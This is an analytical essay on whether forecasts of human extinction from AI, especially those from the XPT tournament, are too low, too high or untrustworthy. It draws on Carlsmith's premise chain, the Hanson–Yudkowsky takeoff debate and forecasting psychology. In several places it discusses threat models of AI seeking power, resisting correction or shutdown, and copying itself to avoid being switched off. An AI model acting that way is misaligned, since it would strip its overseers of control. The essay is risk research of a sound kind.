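In early February 2020, Piper told her family to plan for quarantine. She later acknowledged that she was milder in print because she didn't want to sound alarmist or go further than the health officials who were still calling the risk low. Zucker takes this as a sign that even good forecasters hold back.

Participants in the XPT were under less pressure, because they argued with anonymous teammates and nobody was going to quote them in a headline. They might still have avoided numbers that felt ridiculous, and one reader of the results on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, thought he saw signs of this. The more sceptical forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2030 at one in a million. Participants also expected humanity to go extinct within thousands of years. The reader thought many people would give humanity a real chance of getting through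 the present dangers and then lasting for a trillion years, and even a small chance of that makes the average survival time enormous. He suggested that a bias against outlandish answers might have lowered the headline forecasts too.

The extinction dates are weak evidence for this. Bridget Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a median answer of the year 15,000 for superforecasters and 6261 for experts. But the question seems to have asked for the year by which extinction is 50% likely, not for an average. A 1% chance of lasting a trillion years would raise the average hugely but hardly change the year by which extinction is 50% likely. The question also defined "human" biologically. A future being counted if it descended from the people of 2022 through live births, could have fertile offspring with them, or would look like a member of the genus *Homo* to half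 a panel of biologists. If everyone became software, humanity would count as extinct, even if the software lived happily for a trillion years.

The dates are also later than the same groups' shorter-run forecasts would suggest. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. If the risk continued at the same yearly rate, the chance of extinction would reach 50% around the year 7400, but they said 15,000. The experts gave a 6% chance by 2100, which would put the 50% date around 2900, but they said 6261. Both groups therefore seem to have expected the danger to decline, which is roughly what the reader thought they were too timid to say. Williams also reports that the experts gave a 12.5% chance to a self-sustaining space colony by 2100, so they didn't dismiss everything that sounds like science fiction.

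The one-in-a-million figure is harder to defend. As the reader said, a probability that low needs an extremely good reference class, and AI doesn't have one. The figure could come from embarrassment, or from the overconfidence of someone who looked at the AI systems of 2022 and saw nothing that could kill 800 million people within eight years.

Whether a forecast sounds absurd also depends on the audience. Among health officials in February 2020, it was awkward to predict a global quarantine. People who work on existential risk may find it more awkward to put the chance of extinction from AI at one in a thousand than to give a much higher number. Many of the XPT's experts had some contact with effective altruism, so social pressure could have raised their forecasts while lowering other people's.

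### Predicting the end without the path

A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict which moves will beat her, but she can be nearly certain that she will lose. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity would be in the same position against a much smarter AI. If they are right, it is a mistake to demand a detailed story of how AI would kill humanity and to lower the probability when each story sounds far-fetched. Yudkowsky had already favoured what he called "weak, vague" predictions from causes in his 2010 essay, such as the prediction that some AI will eventually improve itself very rapidly, without saying when or how.

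The chess comparison carries over to human extinction only if several things are true:

- People build AI that is far better than humans at planning, persuasion, engineering and most other things that give power over the world.
- The AI ends up with goals that its makers did not intend, and which it can pursue better without humans or without regard for them.
- People can't correct the AI or switch it off once they notice.
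- Nothing else stops it, such as an international ban, a rival AI or a lucky accident.

Someone who gives each of these four premises a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Someone who gives each a 25% chance gets 0.4%, which is almost exactly the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI. Neither needs to know how the catastrophe would happen. Most of the disagreement is probably about the last three premises, because even the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration expected very capable AI by 2100.

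Besides the grandmaster's superior skill, the beginner's confidence also rests on knowing that strong players have beaten weak ones in countless earlier games, that the rules don't change halfway through, and that her opponent wants to win. Without that knowledge, she would have to reason from theory alone. Theory can be enough when people have tested it thoroughly, which is why nobody needs to follow individual molecules to know that an ice cube will melt in hot tea. But nobody yet has a comparable theory of what goals a very capable AI will have.

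Another difficulty is that the argument is about what happens eventually, while the XPT forecasts were for 2100. The two sides in the collaboration were already fairly close on the next thousand years, so the argument could be right about the end state without changing the 2100 forecasts.

### From uncertainty to a lean

Most of these arguments give reasons to be less sure of a low forecast. Being less sure isn't the same as raising the number, but near zero the two are closely connected. Suppose a skeptic at 0.12%, the median in the 2023 collaboration, admits a one-in-ten chance that the concerned group is reasoning correctly and that 20% is the right figure. Her forecast should become

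0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

which is about eighteen times higher. A concerned forecaster who makes the same concession to the skeptics only comes down from 20% to 18%. Doubt about method pulls low forecasts up much more than it pulls high ones down.

A skeptic can answer that her 0.12% already includes an allowance for being wrong. But even if the whole 0.12% came from that allowance, she would be giving the concerned group's reasoning a weight of only 0.6%. That is very confident for a question on which neither side has a track record, and it is probably the best reason to think the lowest forecasts are too low. The argument is much weaker against the XPT experts' 3%. Anyone who announces a 20% chance of doom could also demand the same adjustment, so the weight has to depend on the quality of the reasoning, which the two sides disagree about.

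To show that forecasts are systematically too low, the critics would need a record of unprecedented disasters happening more often than forecasters predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* can't provide one. It covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, as the critics would expect, but those forecasts concern how fast the technology advances, not how often it ends in catastrophe.

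## The case that the forecasts are about right or too high

Defenders of low forecasts do have a record to point to, though it consists of disasters that people predicted and that never came.

### Predictions of doom

Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return and end the world on 22 October 1844. In December 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told a meeting of American scientists that some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years unless countries agreed to restrain the arms race. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. Famines killed a few million people at most in that decade, and the world's population has more than doubled since he wrote.

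*Critical Review of The Precipice*, an essay on Ord's book, cites the long history of end-of-the-world predictions as evidence against his claim that humanity is now in unusual danger. Almost none of the predictions in this reference class came true, so the next one probably won't either.

Miller fits poorly in that class because he worked from the Book of Daniel, so his failure is weak evidence about forecasts based on biology or computer science. Snow and Ehrlich are fairer comparisons, because both reasoned from trends that other scientists could check. The disasters they predicted would also have left survivors to record them.

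Ehrlich was wrong largely because he left out how people would respond. Farmers in India, Pakistan and elsewhere planted new high-yielding wheat and rice, and in most countries families began to have fewer children. Anyone who projects a danger forward and assumes the response to it won't change will tend to be too alarmed. That seems to be a lesson for forecasters of AI and pandemics, though some of them already apply it. Ord says his estimates allow for humanity making substantial efforts against the risks, and that they would have been much higher otherwise.

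Snow's prediction is harder to score because it was conditional, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. He may have been wrong about the danger, or he may have helped to reduce it.

A list of failed alarms also leaves out reassurances that proved wrong. *Don't Worry*, a blog post that compares early fears of nuclear fission with present talk about AI, describes a 1940 article in *Scientific American* called "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". Recent experiments had made people wonder whether uranium in Columbia University's laboratories might blow up New York. That uranium never did, but five years later the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with nuclear bombs.

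Predicting doom is also different from giving it a small probability. Snow and Ehrlich claimed to be certain, or nearly so, and their failures are good evidence against anyone who claims such certainty now. But if scientists had made thirty independent predictions of extinction, each with a true probability of 3% (the XPT experts' figure for extinction from AI), there would be a 40% chance that none had come true. About a hundred would have to fail before 3% looked doubtful, and it would be hard to find that many serious scientific predictions of human extinction whose deadlines have passed.

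### Why detailed stories seem likely

Predictions of catastrophe may be convincing partly because of the way people tell them. At a conference in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations completely in the coming year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, 0.47% on average against 0.14%, according to their 1983 paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*.

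An invasion and a break together cannot be more probable than a break alone, because every future with both includes a break. Rating a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts is called the *conjunction fallacy*. An invasion would explain the break, which makes the story easier to believe even though the extra detail can only make it less probable.

Stories about AI catastrophe often have many steps. Suppose there are six, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. A listener who nods at every step may come away thinking that the ending is likely too, but

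0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.12

so the whole story has only about a 12% chance.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this multiplication openly, in a report for Open Philanthropy. He gave a probability to each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier ones were true:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals (65%).
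- People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Systems with the intended goals are much harder to build than systems that lack them but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of these faulty systems seek power over humans in ways that do great damage (65%).
- The problem grows until humanity has lost nearly all its power (40%).
- That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

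Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises gives about 5% for the conclusion, even though no single premise looks far-fetched and four are more likely than not. A year later, he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

However, multiplying the percentages is correct only if each one assumes the earlier steps have happened, as Carlsmith's do. People easily forget this and rate each step on its own. Suppose all six steps depend on a single fact, such as whether AI is much easier to build than to control, and there is a 70% chance that it is. Then the steps will happen together or not at all, so the chance of all six is 70%. Rating each step separately at 70% and multiplying would give about 12%.

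A chain also covers only one route to disaster. Three independent routes with a 12% chance each would make the total chance of catastrophe nearly one in three. Soares made a related objection in his review of Carlsmith's report, where he argued that survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. If humanity has to get through six hurdles, with a 70% chance at each, its chance of surviving is about 12%.

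*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a similar complaint. In his breakdown, Carlsmith asks whether the world will avoid a catastrophe, rather than how it will reach a condition in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The reviewer suspects that this framing leads people to give lower estimates of the risk. A likely reason is that people give a low probability to an outcome they can't picture, whether it's the disaster or the safe condition.

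The conjunction fallacy is a good reason not to base a forecast on one gripping scenario, but it doesn't determine what the forecast should be. Among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, Soares put the risk above 77%, while the philosopher David Thorstad put it at about one in five million. Carlsmith's own estimate of 5% is thirteen times the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, even though his deadline is thirty years earlier. However, he was forecasting a broader event than extinction.

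### Who studies a danger and who wins a tournament

People who think a danger is serious are more likely to spend their careers on it, and this alone can raise a field's median estimate. Suppose 1,000 graduates look into a danger. A hundred of them conclude that it has a 10% chance of causing disaster, and the other 900 put the chance at 0.1%. Half of the worried graduates go into the field, along with ten of the others. The field now has sixty experts with a median estimate of 10%, although 900 of the 1,000 graduates put the risk at 0.1%.

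This kind of selection probably raised the median forecast of the XPT's experts, many of whom had links to effective altruism. Nobody knows by how much, because nobody surveyed the people who looked into AI risk, found it unconvincing and moved on to other work.

People also select which dangers to focus on, and this can favour the overestimated ones. Suppose ten dangers are equally unlikely, and the first estimates of them are wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction. The dangers that rank highest, and so get the conferences and funding, will mostly be ones that somebody overestimated. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. It is worst where there is least evidence, and the dangers that existential-risk researchers fear most tend to be the hardest to analyse. But if the probabilities of the dangers differ a lot, the top one may rank first because it is the most likely.

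Experts selected in this way can still be useful. People who find volcanoes alarming are probably more likely to become volcanologists, and they are still the right people to ask about a volcano. But specialists in human extinction have no equivalent of the long record of eruptions that volcanologists can use to correct their views.

The superforecasters were also selected, based on short-range questions where expecting little to change is usually a good policy. People with excellent judgment will do well on such questions, but so will people with a firm habit of expecting continuity, and the scores can't fully separate the two. Someone with that habit could therefore become a superforecaster before facing a question about a real break with the past, where the habit would first do harm.

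The XPT shows signs of this habit. One superforecaster who was more worried than most recalled that many of the others saw recent AI progress as the same kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before. Several decades of disappointments are a reference class, and it probably looked like a good one in the summer of 2022.

Doubts about the technology explain only part of the low forecast. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked the superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would exist by 2070. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%, which is still a third of the experts' figure. Most of them apparently thought that humanity could survive alongside such machines.

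### Hanson against the sudden takeover

Short-range forecasting contests and a lack of interest in the subject don't explain Robin Hanson's low estimate. He and Yudkowsky argued about advanced AI for weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and debated it again in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might build an AI able to improve its own design, and that each improvement would make the next one easier. He thought the AI would soon make decades' worth of human progress in a short time, and that nothing else in the world could then compete with it.

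Hanson doubted that one project could leave everyone else behind. He expected something much more like the farming and industrial revolutions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with the path from mechanical gears to the steam engine to the railway, in which many people improved many devices over decades and each device helped others invent the next. Such a change could still be very fast by historical standards, since Hanson's extrapolation of past growth has the world economy doubling every week or two.

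As evidence, Hanson said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that most innovation consists of many small improvements and an occasional bigger one, and that academic progress, measured by citations per paper, isn't "lumpy" in any field. If AI advances in small steps, the leading project gains only a little from each improvement, and its rivals have time to copy it.

*[Linkpost] What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023) gives a shorter version of this argument. Hanson says a sudden takeover needs an advance that is very large, improves abilities across the board, and is kept secret by one project for a long time. He says each of these is quite rare among technologies, and all three together are rarer still. He adds that AI systems may not naturally become agents with their own goals, and that owners who test and monitor a profitable AI would probably notice if its values changed radically.

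The argument has some merit, but it relies on another chain of conditions, and these may well depend on each other. A company that made a huge leap would have more reason than usual to keep it secret. A method that improved an AI's ability to do research might be both a large advance and a broad one for the same reason. If one in ten technologies had each feature and the features were independent, one in a thousand would have all three. If the features tend to occur together, the true share could be much higher.

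A commenter on Hanson's 2023 post objected that Hanson saw AIs either as passive tools that people control or as sentient agents with rights and interests. That division leaves out an AI that stubbornly pursues a goal but is neither obedient nor a person, which is the kind that worries most of Hanson's opponents.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky seems to have changed his view much. Hanson debated the investor and AI critic Liron Shapira in July 2024. *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* (Shapira, 2024) lists Hanson's probability of doom as under 1% and Shapira's as around 50%. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, Shapira complains, rather admiringly, that Hanson has a supporting study for every claim and a further claim behind every study. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025, and in February 2026 Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist in Austin, was still inviting people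 to question Soares about it.

Today Hanson could point out that several companies have stayed close together at the front, that they sell successive versions to the public, and that much of the progress has come from spending more on computer chips. This pattern looks more like the industrial revolution than like a lone project in a basement. Yudkowsky could answer that the systems turned out to be very general. The same program can write an essay, fix software and discuss a medical scan, so the "broad" part of Hanson's chain no longer looks rare. He could add that nobody has yet seen what happens when an AI does nearly all of the research on its successor, which was central to his scenario.

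*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the side predictions both men made in the debate, about what should happen before superhuman AI arrives, and judges that Hanson "probably does a little better". His record on timing is less impressive. In the 2019 AI Impacts interview, he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several, and that the boom then under way looked like earlier ones. So a forecaster might reasonably trust his view that progress comes in many steps but give little weight to his view of how long they will take.

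Even if Hanson is entirely right about suddenness, that alone doesn't bring the total risk below 1%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes a passage from Ord's book that also describes a gradual scenario, in which people hand over more and more power to AI systems until inhuman values shape the future. That could happen without any single project getting ahead.

### An estimate that shrinks

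David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in his blog series "Exaggerating the Risks" that leading figures in effective altruism put current existential risk substantially too high. He examines individual estimates one by one, starting with Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century.

Ord's book contains surprisingly little about how climate change might do this. Ord reports that human emissions almost certainly cannot cause a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans would boil away. A milder version, the moist greenhouse effect, is harder to rule out, though the simulation behind the worry modelled a planet covered in water. Extreme heat could make large regions unlivable, but Ord says that even 20°C of warming, far beyond ordinary projections for this century, would leave many coasts and some highlands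 tolerable. Apart from these, the 1 in 1,000 is mostly an allowance for things that nobody has thought of or understood.

Thorstad then turned to a report of several hundred pages by the researcher John Halstead, which 19 experts checked. It covers every route from climate change to extinction that Halstead could find. Halstead thinks warming is very unlikely to kill everyone directly. He puts the indirect risk, for example from wars that warming makes more likely, at roughly 1 in 100,000, and says he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. His best guess is a hundredth of Ord's. Ord warns that his own estimates indicate only the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low, but a factor of 100 is far outside that margin.

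The smaller estimate also has weaknesses. A contributor to the discussion of *The most important climate change uncertainty* argues that economic models of warming leave out war and mass migration because they are so hard to model, and that such models therefore cannot show that these dangers are unlikely. He adds that this is no reason to think collapse is likely. *Climate change problem profile*, a discussion of the climate page of the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, quotes the group's guess that the indirect contribution is something like 1 in 1,000, which brings the estimate back to Ord's.

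Ord later reassessed the danger in *The Precipice Revisited* and found that very high temperatures looked less likely than before. But a commenter noted that between 2014 and 2022 the UN's climate panel came to expect serious harm at lower temperatures, which could offset some of the improvement.

Thorstad seems to be right that Ord's figure for climate change is much less solid than it looks, but even removing climate change altogether would barely change Ord's total. He puts all existential risk over the century at one in six, or about 17%. Climate change accounts for a tenth of a percentage point of that, and AI and engineered pandemics account for most of the rest.

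Thorstad's broader claim requires the same thing to happen with AI, where he has fewer sources to follow. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) examines mathematical results meant to prove that AI systems with many different goals will tend to seek power, and argues that the leading ones face five problems. Thorstad also distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. More power would help almost any agent, even a toad, to get what it wants, but it doesn't follow that the toad, or an AI, will try to take power from all of humanity.

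That is a fair point about the logic, but toads are a somewhat weak comparison. A very capable planner could work out that controlling the world's factories would be useful, which a toad can't, so the inference from "power would help" to "it will try to get power" is stronger for the AI. Finding a flaw in an argument for danger should lower one's estimate of the risk only to what it would have been without the argument. Thorstad's figure of one in five million depends heavily on that starting estimate being very low.

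### More than a habit of saying no

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks that people need good reasons to confidently dismiss the possibility that superintelligent AI is near. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (Chappell 2026) argues that nobody can be sure it is more than a decade away, and that a reasonable person should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. A commenter replied that the starting point should be far lower, because each possible decade has much less than a 1% chance of being the one in which superintelligence arrives. He added that present systems lack abilities that superintelligence would need, so their progress is no evidence that it is near.

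This reasoning is close to saying no purely out of habit. The reader gives no source for his starting figure, and he couldn't get one from the historical record. People have been building electronic computers for about eight decades, and if the chance of superintelligence had been 5% in each decade, there would still be a 66% chance of having seen none. He also sets aside the progress of current AI systems, which is the main thing that could have changed his mind.

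The superforecasters gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, so they were not refusing to imagine bad outcomes. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts also tended to give lower risks, which suggests that the low forecasters weren't the careless ones. But neither fact supports the specific figure of 0.38% for extinction from AI. Defenders of that figure have to explain which step on the way to extinction would probably fail, and why.

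Skeptics also have to say what they would expect to see if they were wrong. Hanson's argument meets this test fairly well, because it would be heavily undermined if one company used a secret method to pull far ahead of all the others. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration met it too, when they agreed that evidence of an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown would raise their forecast tenfold. Someone who says no out of habit would have no reason to change their forecast. Even so, the skeptics' new forecast would be only a twentieth of the concerned group's, and they would still have to explain why they expected humans to regain control of such a system.

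## The case that such small probabilities cannot be trusted in either direction

Everyone quoted so far treats a figure like 0.38% as an estimate that might be too low or too high. Others think it has so little basis that arguing about the direction of its error is a waste of time.

An older form of this complaint holds that a unique event has no probability at all. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* cites John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes as sceptics of this kind, along with the usual reply that every event is unique in some way, depending on the reference class. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that people can sensibly give probabilities to one-off events, and they don't mind if academics or companies estimate the probability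 of human extinction, but they object to governments acting on those estimates.

### Three grounds for a number

They think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in three ways: by pointing to past frequencies, to a theory, or to her own trained judgment.

Car insurers can rely on past frequencies because using a different set of past drivers might change their estimates by only 20%. For AI, people have tried to estimate the risk from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these indicates how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it, which are the main unknowns. Their objection applies equally to alarmed forecasters who cite extinct mammals and calm forecasters who cite a long record of gradual change.

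A good theory can support a probability estimate without past cases. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect on a stakeout at exactly two-thirds. The man is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and Holmes has worked out everything except which bust contains it. Asteroids are the nearest real example. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones that nobody has seen. They can then use nuclear test data and some physics to estimate roughly how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. Nobody has anything like this for AI. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the brain's, but that assumption is much shakier and doesn't help predict whether people would lose control.

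The remaining basis for these probabilities is judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the XPT participants' explanations of their forecasts and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. Participants suggested, for example, that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. A superforecaster's record isn't enough reason to trust such speculation, just as nobody would believe someone with a superb record on elections who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

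The alien example is a little unfair, because most people already have good reasons to think a landing very unlikely. If the same forecaster gave a 20% chance to a coup in a country we knew nothing about, we would probably take her seriously. AI lies in between. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, because there are enough of them to find out who predicts them well. Some early steps in an argument like Carlsmith's are close to milestones, such as whether people will be able to build AI that plans and acts. The objection is much stronger against later steps, such as whether humanity could recover from a loss of control, because they are not close to milestones.

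Even a good model of AI risk could not account for the chance that the model itself is wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that forecasters must allow for errors in their own reasoning, and that for rare disasters this allowance is often larger than the risk they calculated. Most of Ord's figure for climate change was an allowance of this kind.

### How slowly experience teaches

Suppose one forecaster gives a certain catastrophe a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%. A year without the catastrophe had a probability of 0.99 according to the first forecaster and 0.999 according to the second. Each quiet year therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the second by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. The number of quiet years, n, needed to favour her by 20 to 1 comes from

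(0.999/0.99)ⁿ = 20

n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 2.996 / 0.00905 ≈ 331

After eighty years, the evidence would favour her by only about 2 to 1. If the forecasts were 0.01% and 0.001% a year, the wait would be about 33,000 years. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same for centuries, which seems very unlikely for anything involving technology.

The XPT's forecasts for extinction from AI are even harder to test. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the AI experts' 3% by a likelihood ratio of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03 to 1.

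Scoring forecasters on many different questions should be quicker than waiting for one event. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains why a tournament can rank forecasters even though nobody learns the true probabilities. The expected Brier score includes a term p(1 − p), where p is the true probability, and this term is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. Apart from luck, differences between their scores therefore come from how far their forecasts were from the true probabilities.

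Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can reveal a habit of overestimating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, but gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that F would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting a better Brier score than G. F would need about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

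But the trillion depends on F and G answering *different* questions, so that luck on the ordinary questions swamps the small difference between them. If they answer the same questions, as people do in a tournament, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1%. Below that, writing ε for G's floor of 0.01, G's expected score is worse by ε²/3 on average, and the variance of the difference is about ε³/3. The number of these rare-event questions needed for a 95% chance that F comes out ahead is roughly

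1.645² × (ε³/3) / (ε²/3)² ≈ 8.1/ε ≈ 810

That is more questions than the Good Judgment Project asked in four years, and all of them would have to be about very unlikely events. Still, someone could run such a tournament to test skill at the 1% level. That skill seems to be untested so far, since Karger says in 80,000 Hours' *#200* that most evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answers lie between 20% and 80%. The same formula gives about eight million questions for a floor of one in a million, so pessimism about testing skill at that level is justified. Someone who did well on hundreds of questions about unlikely floods and coups might also be poor at forecasting human extinction.

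### One in how many?

The XPT's organisers found that the wording of a survey question greatly affects the general public's answers about the risk of extinction, which suggests that people don't have stable beliefs about it.

Researchers asked 912 college graduates for the probability of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, they asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1-in-X chance", after first showing them ten examples of known probabilities. These included a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning over a lifetime and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president.

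| Extinction by 2100 | Median, as a percentage | Median, as "1 in X" | Percentage answer is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Nobody can coherently believe both answers. The likely explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency to shift an estimate toward a number one has just seen or a range the question seems to invite. A request for a percentage suggests an answer between 1 and 99. The examples in the follow-up suggested much smaller numbers, and both medians were not far from the odds of becoming president.

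The follow-up changed the format and the examples together, so it can't show which had the larger effect, and readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about it. One proposed giving some people the rare examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and others common events as odds (1 in 6 for rolling a five). That experiment would be cheap and would mostly settle the question.

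The answers given in the odds format are hard to believe too, so we can't assume that they show what people really think and that the percentages were inflated. Both XPT groups put the chance of extinction from non-human causes such as asteroids at around 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. The public's estimate of 1 in 15 million for *all* causes is 600 times lower.

### Could the experts have been anchored too?

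An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected the effect to be weaker in the tournament because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A sceptical reader replied that a weaker effect could still be large, since the public's answers moved by a factor of nearly a million. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by a factor of only a thousand, it would fall from 0.38% to 0.00038%.

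Participants gave very small percentages for asteroids, where they had data, but for AI they had other people's guesses to go on. The tournament's reading material listed seven earlier estimates of the AI risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts finished with a median of 3%, and one reader suspected that they had been reluctant to give a number far from those estimates.

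A participant who put extinction from AI at 22% suspected a similar effect in the opposite direction. He thought many people saw Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar figure as the "doomer" position and didn't want to look crazier than that. Another participant guessed that about an eighth of his group had copied Carlsmith's chain of premises and put in their own numbers. So the list could have lowered some forecasts and raised others.

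The superforecasters saw the same material and settled at less than a tenth of 5%, so the list didn't determine the answer. The experts may have been close to the earlier estimates because many of them came from the same circles as the people who made those estimates, and already agreed with them before reading anything. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to assign experts at random to different lists and formats. This gets harder with each new tournament because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the medians from 2022 are now famous enough to be anchors themselves, so future forecasts could move closer together without anyone having learned anything about AI.

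### Better ways of asking

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes the institute's plans for improving forecasts of very small probabilities. People usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but they tend to give it too much weight when asked to think about it. A tournament that asks people to think about extinction for months may therefore lead them to overestimate its probability.

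The institute proposed to check whether good forecasters contradict themselves, and to test them in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. It was also trying out questions that ask whether a risk is larger or smaller than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. One reader suggested asking for the order of magnitude first, then narrowing it down. He also wanted forecasters to see what their answers implied. For example, someone who gives 1% to extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics should be told that she has attributed 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics.

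One XPT participant recalled teammates who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, since anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Consistency checks will catch mistakes like that, but a forecaster whose numbers are all ten times too high can still be consistent. Simulated worlds would provide useful evidence of whether people handle small probabilities well in a world that follows rules somebody wrote, but much of the difficulty with AI is that nobody knows the rules. Comparisons with lightning may bring back the anchor that caused problems in the public survey.

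Another reader thought the definition of extinction was part of the problem. The XPT's definition requires more than 99.9999% of people to die, and the tournament didn't ask about any outcome between a catastrophe and extinction. A disaster that kills 99% of people leaves 80 million survivors, but someone who pictures such a disaster may mistakenly give its probability as that of extinction. The reader expected extinction forecasts to fall if the tournament also asked about death tolls in between. This seems plausible and would be easy to test.

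Some people argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should be cautious and treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger one. But the reader who suggested orders of magnitude thought the very smallest forecasts are more likely to be too high than too low, because people rarely think about one-in-a-hundred-million events and will say 0.001% when they mean "about as unlikely as anything gets". That is only his hunch, and it concerns numbers far below the 0.38% that people usually argue about.

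### Five forecasts and three averages

Even if every forecaster reported her belief perfectly, someone would still have to combine their forecasts. Suppose five people put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%.

| Way of combining them | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle forecast | 1% |
| Arithmetic mean | (0.01 + 0.1 + 1 + 10 + 50) / 5 | 12.2% |
| Geometric mean | (0.01 × 0.1 × 1 × 10 × 50)^(1/5) | 0.87% |

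The arithmetic mean is fourteen times the geometric mean, a bigger gap than between the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest forecasts. If the most worried person goes from 50% to 90%, it rises to 20.2%, while the median stays at 1% and the geometric mean barely moves. The geometric mean is instead sensitive to very low forecasts. It falls to about 0.0055% if the least worried person says one in a quadrillion, and to zero if that person says zero.

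Several superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero, and among the rest the highest forecast was about 100 billion times the lowest. The XPT's headline figures are medians, which ignore how far the extreme forecasts are from the rest. This limits the effect of careless answers, but it also hides the fact that some thoughtful people are very worried.

Which average is right depends on why the forecasters disagree. If exactly one of the five has the correct model, and each is equally likely to be the one, the probability of disaster is the arithmetic mean, 12.2%. If all five are making noisy guesses at the same quantity, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean or the median makes more sense. For AI, the disagreement looks more like rival models than noise, which favours something closer to the arithmetic mean.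 But the arithmetic mean is right only if the models deserve equal weight, and nobody has a good way to weight them. Averaging also can't remove an error that most of the forecasters share.

### Deciding without a number

The obvious reply is that governments have to do something, and whatever they do implies a probability. Karger makes a version of this point in the 80,000 Hours interview. Policymakers who hold hearings on existential risk already assume the danger is big enough to matter, but they rarely state a figure that anyone could dispute.

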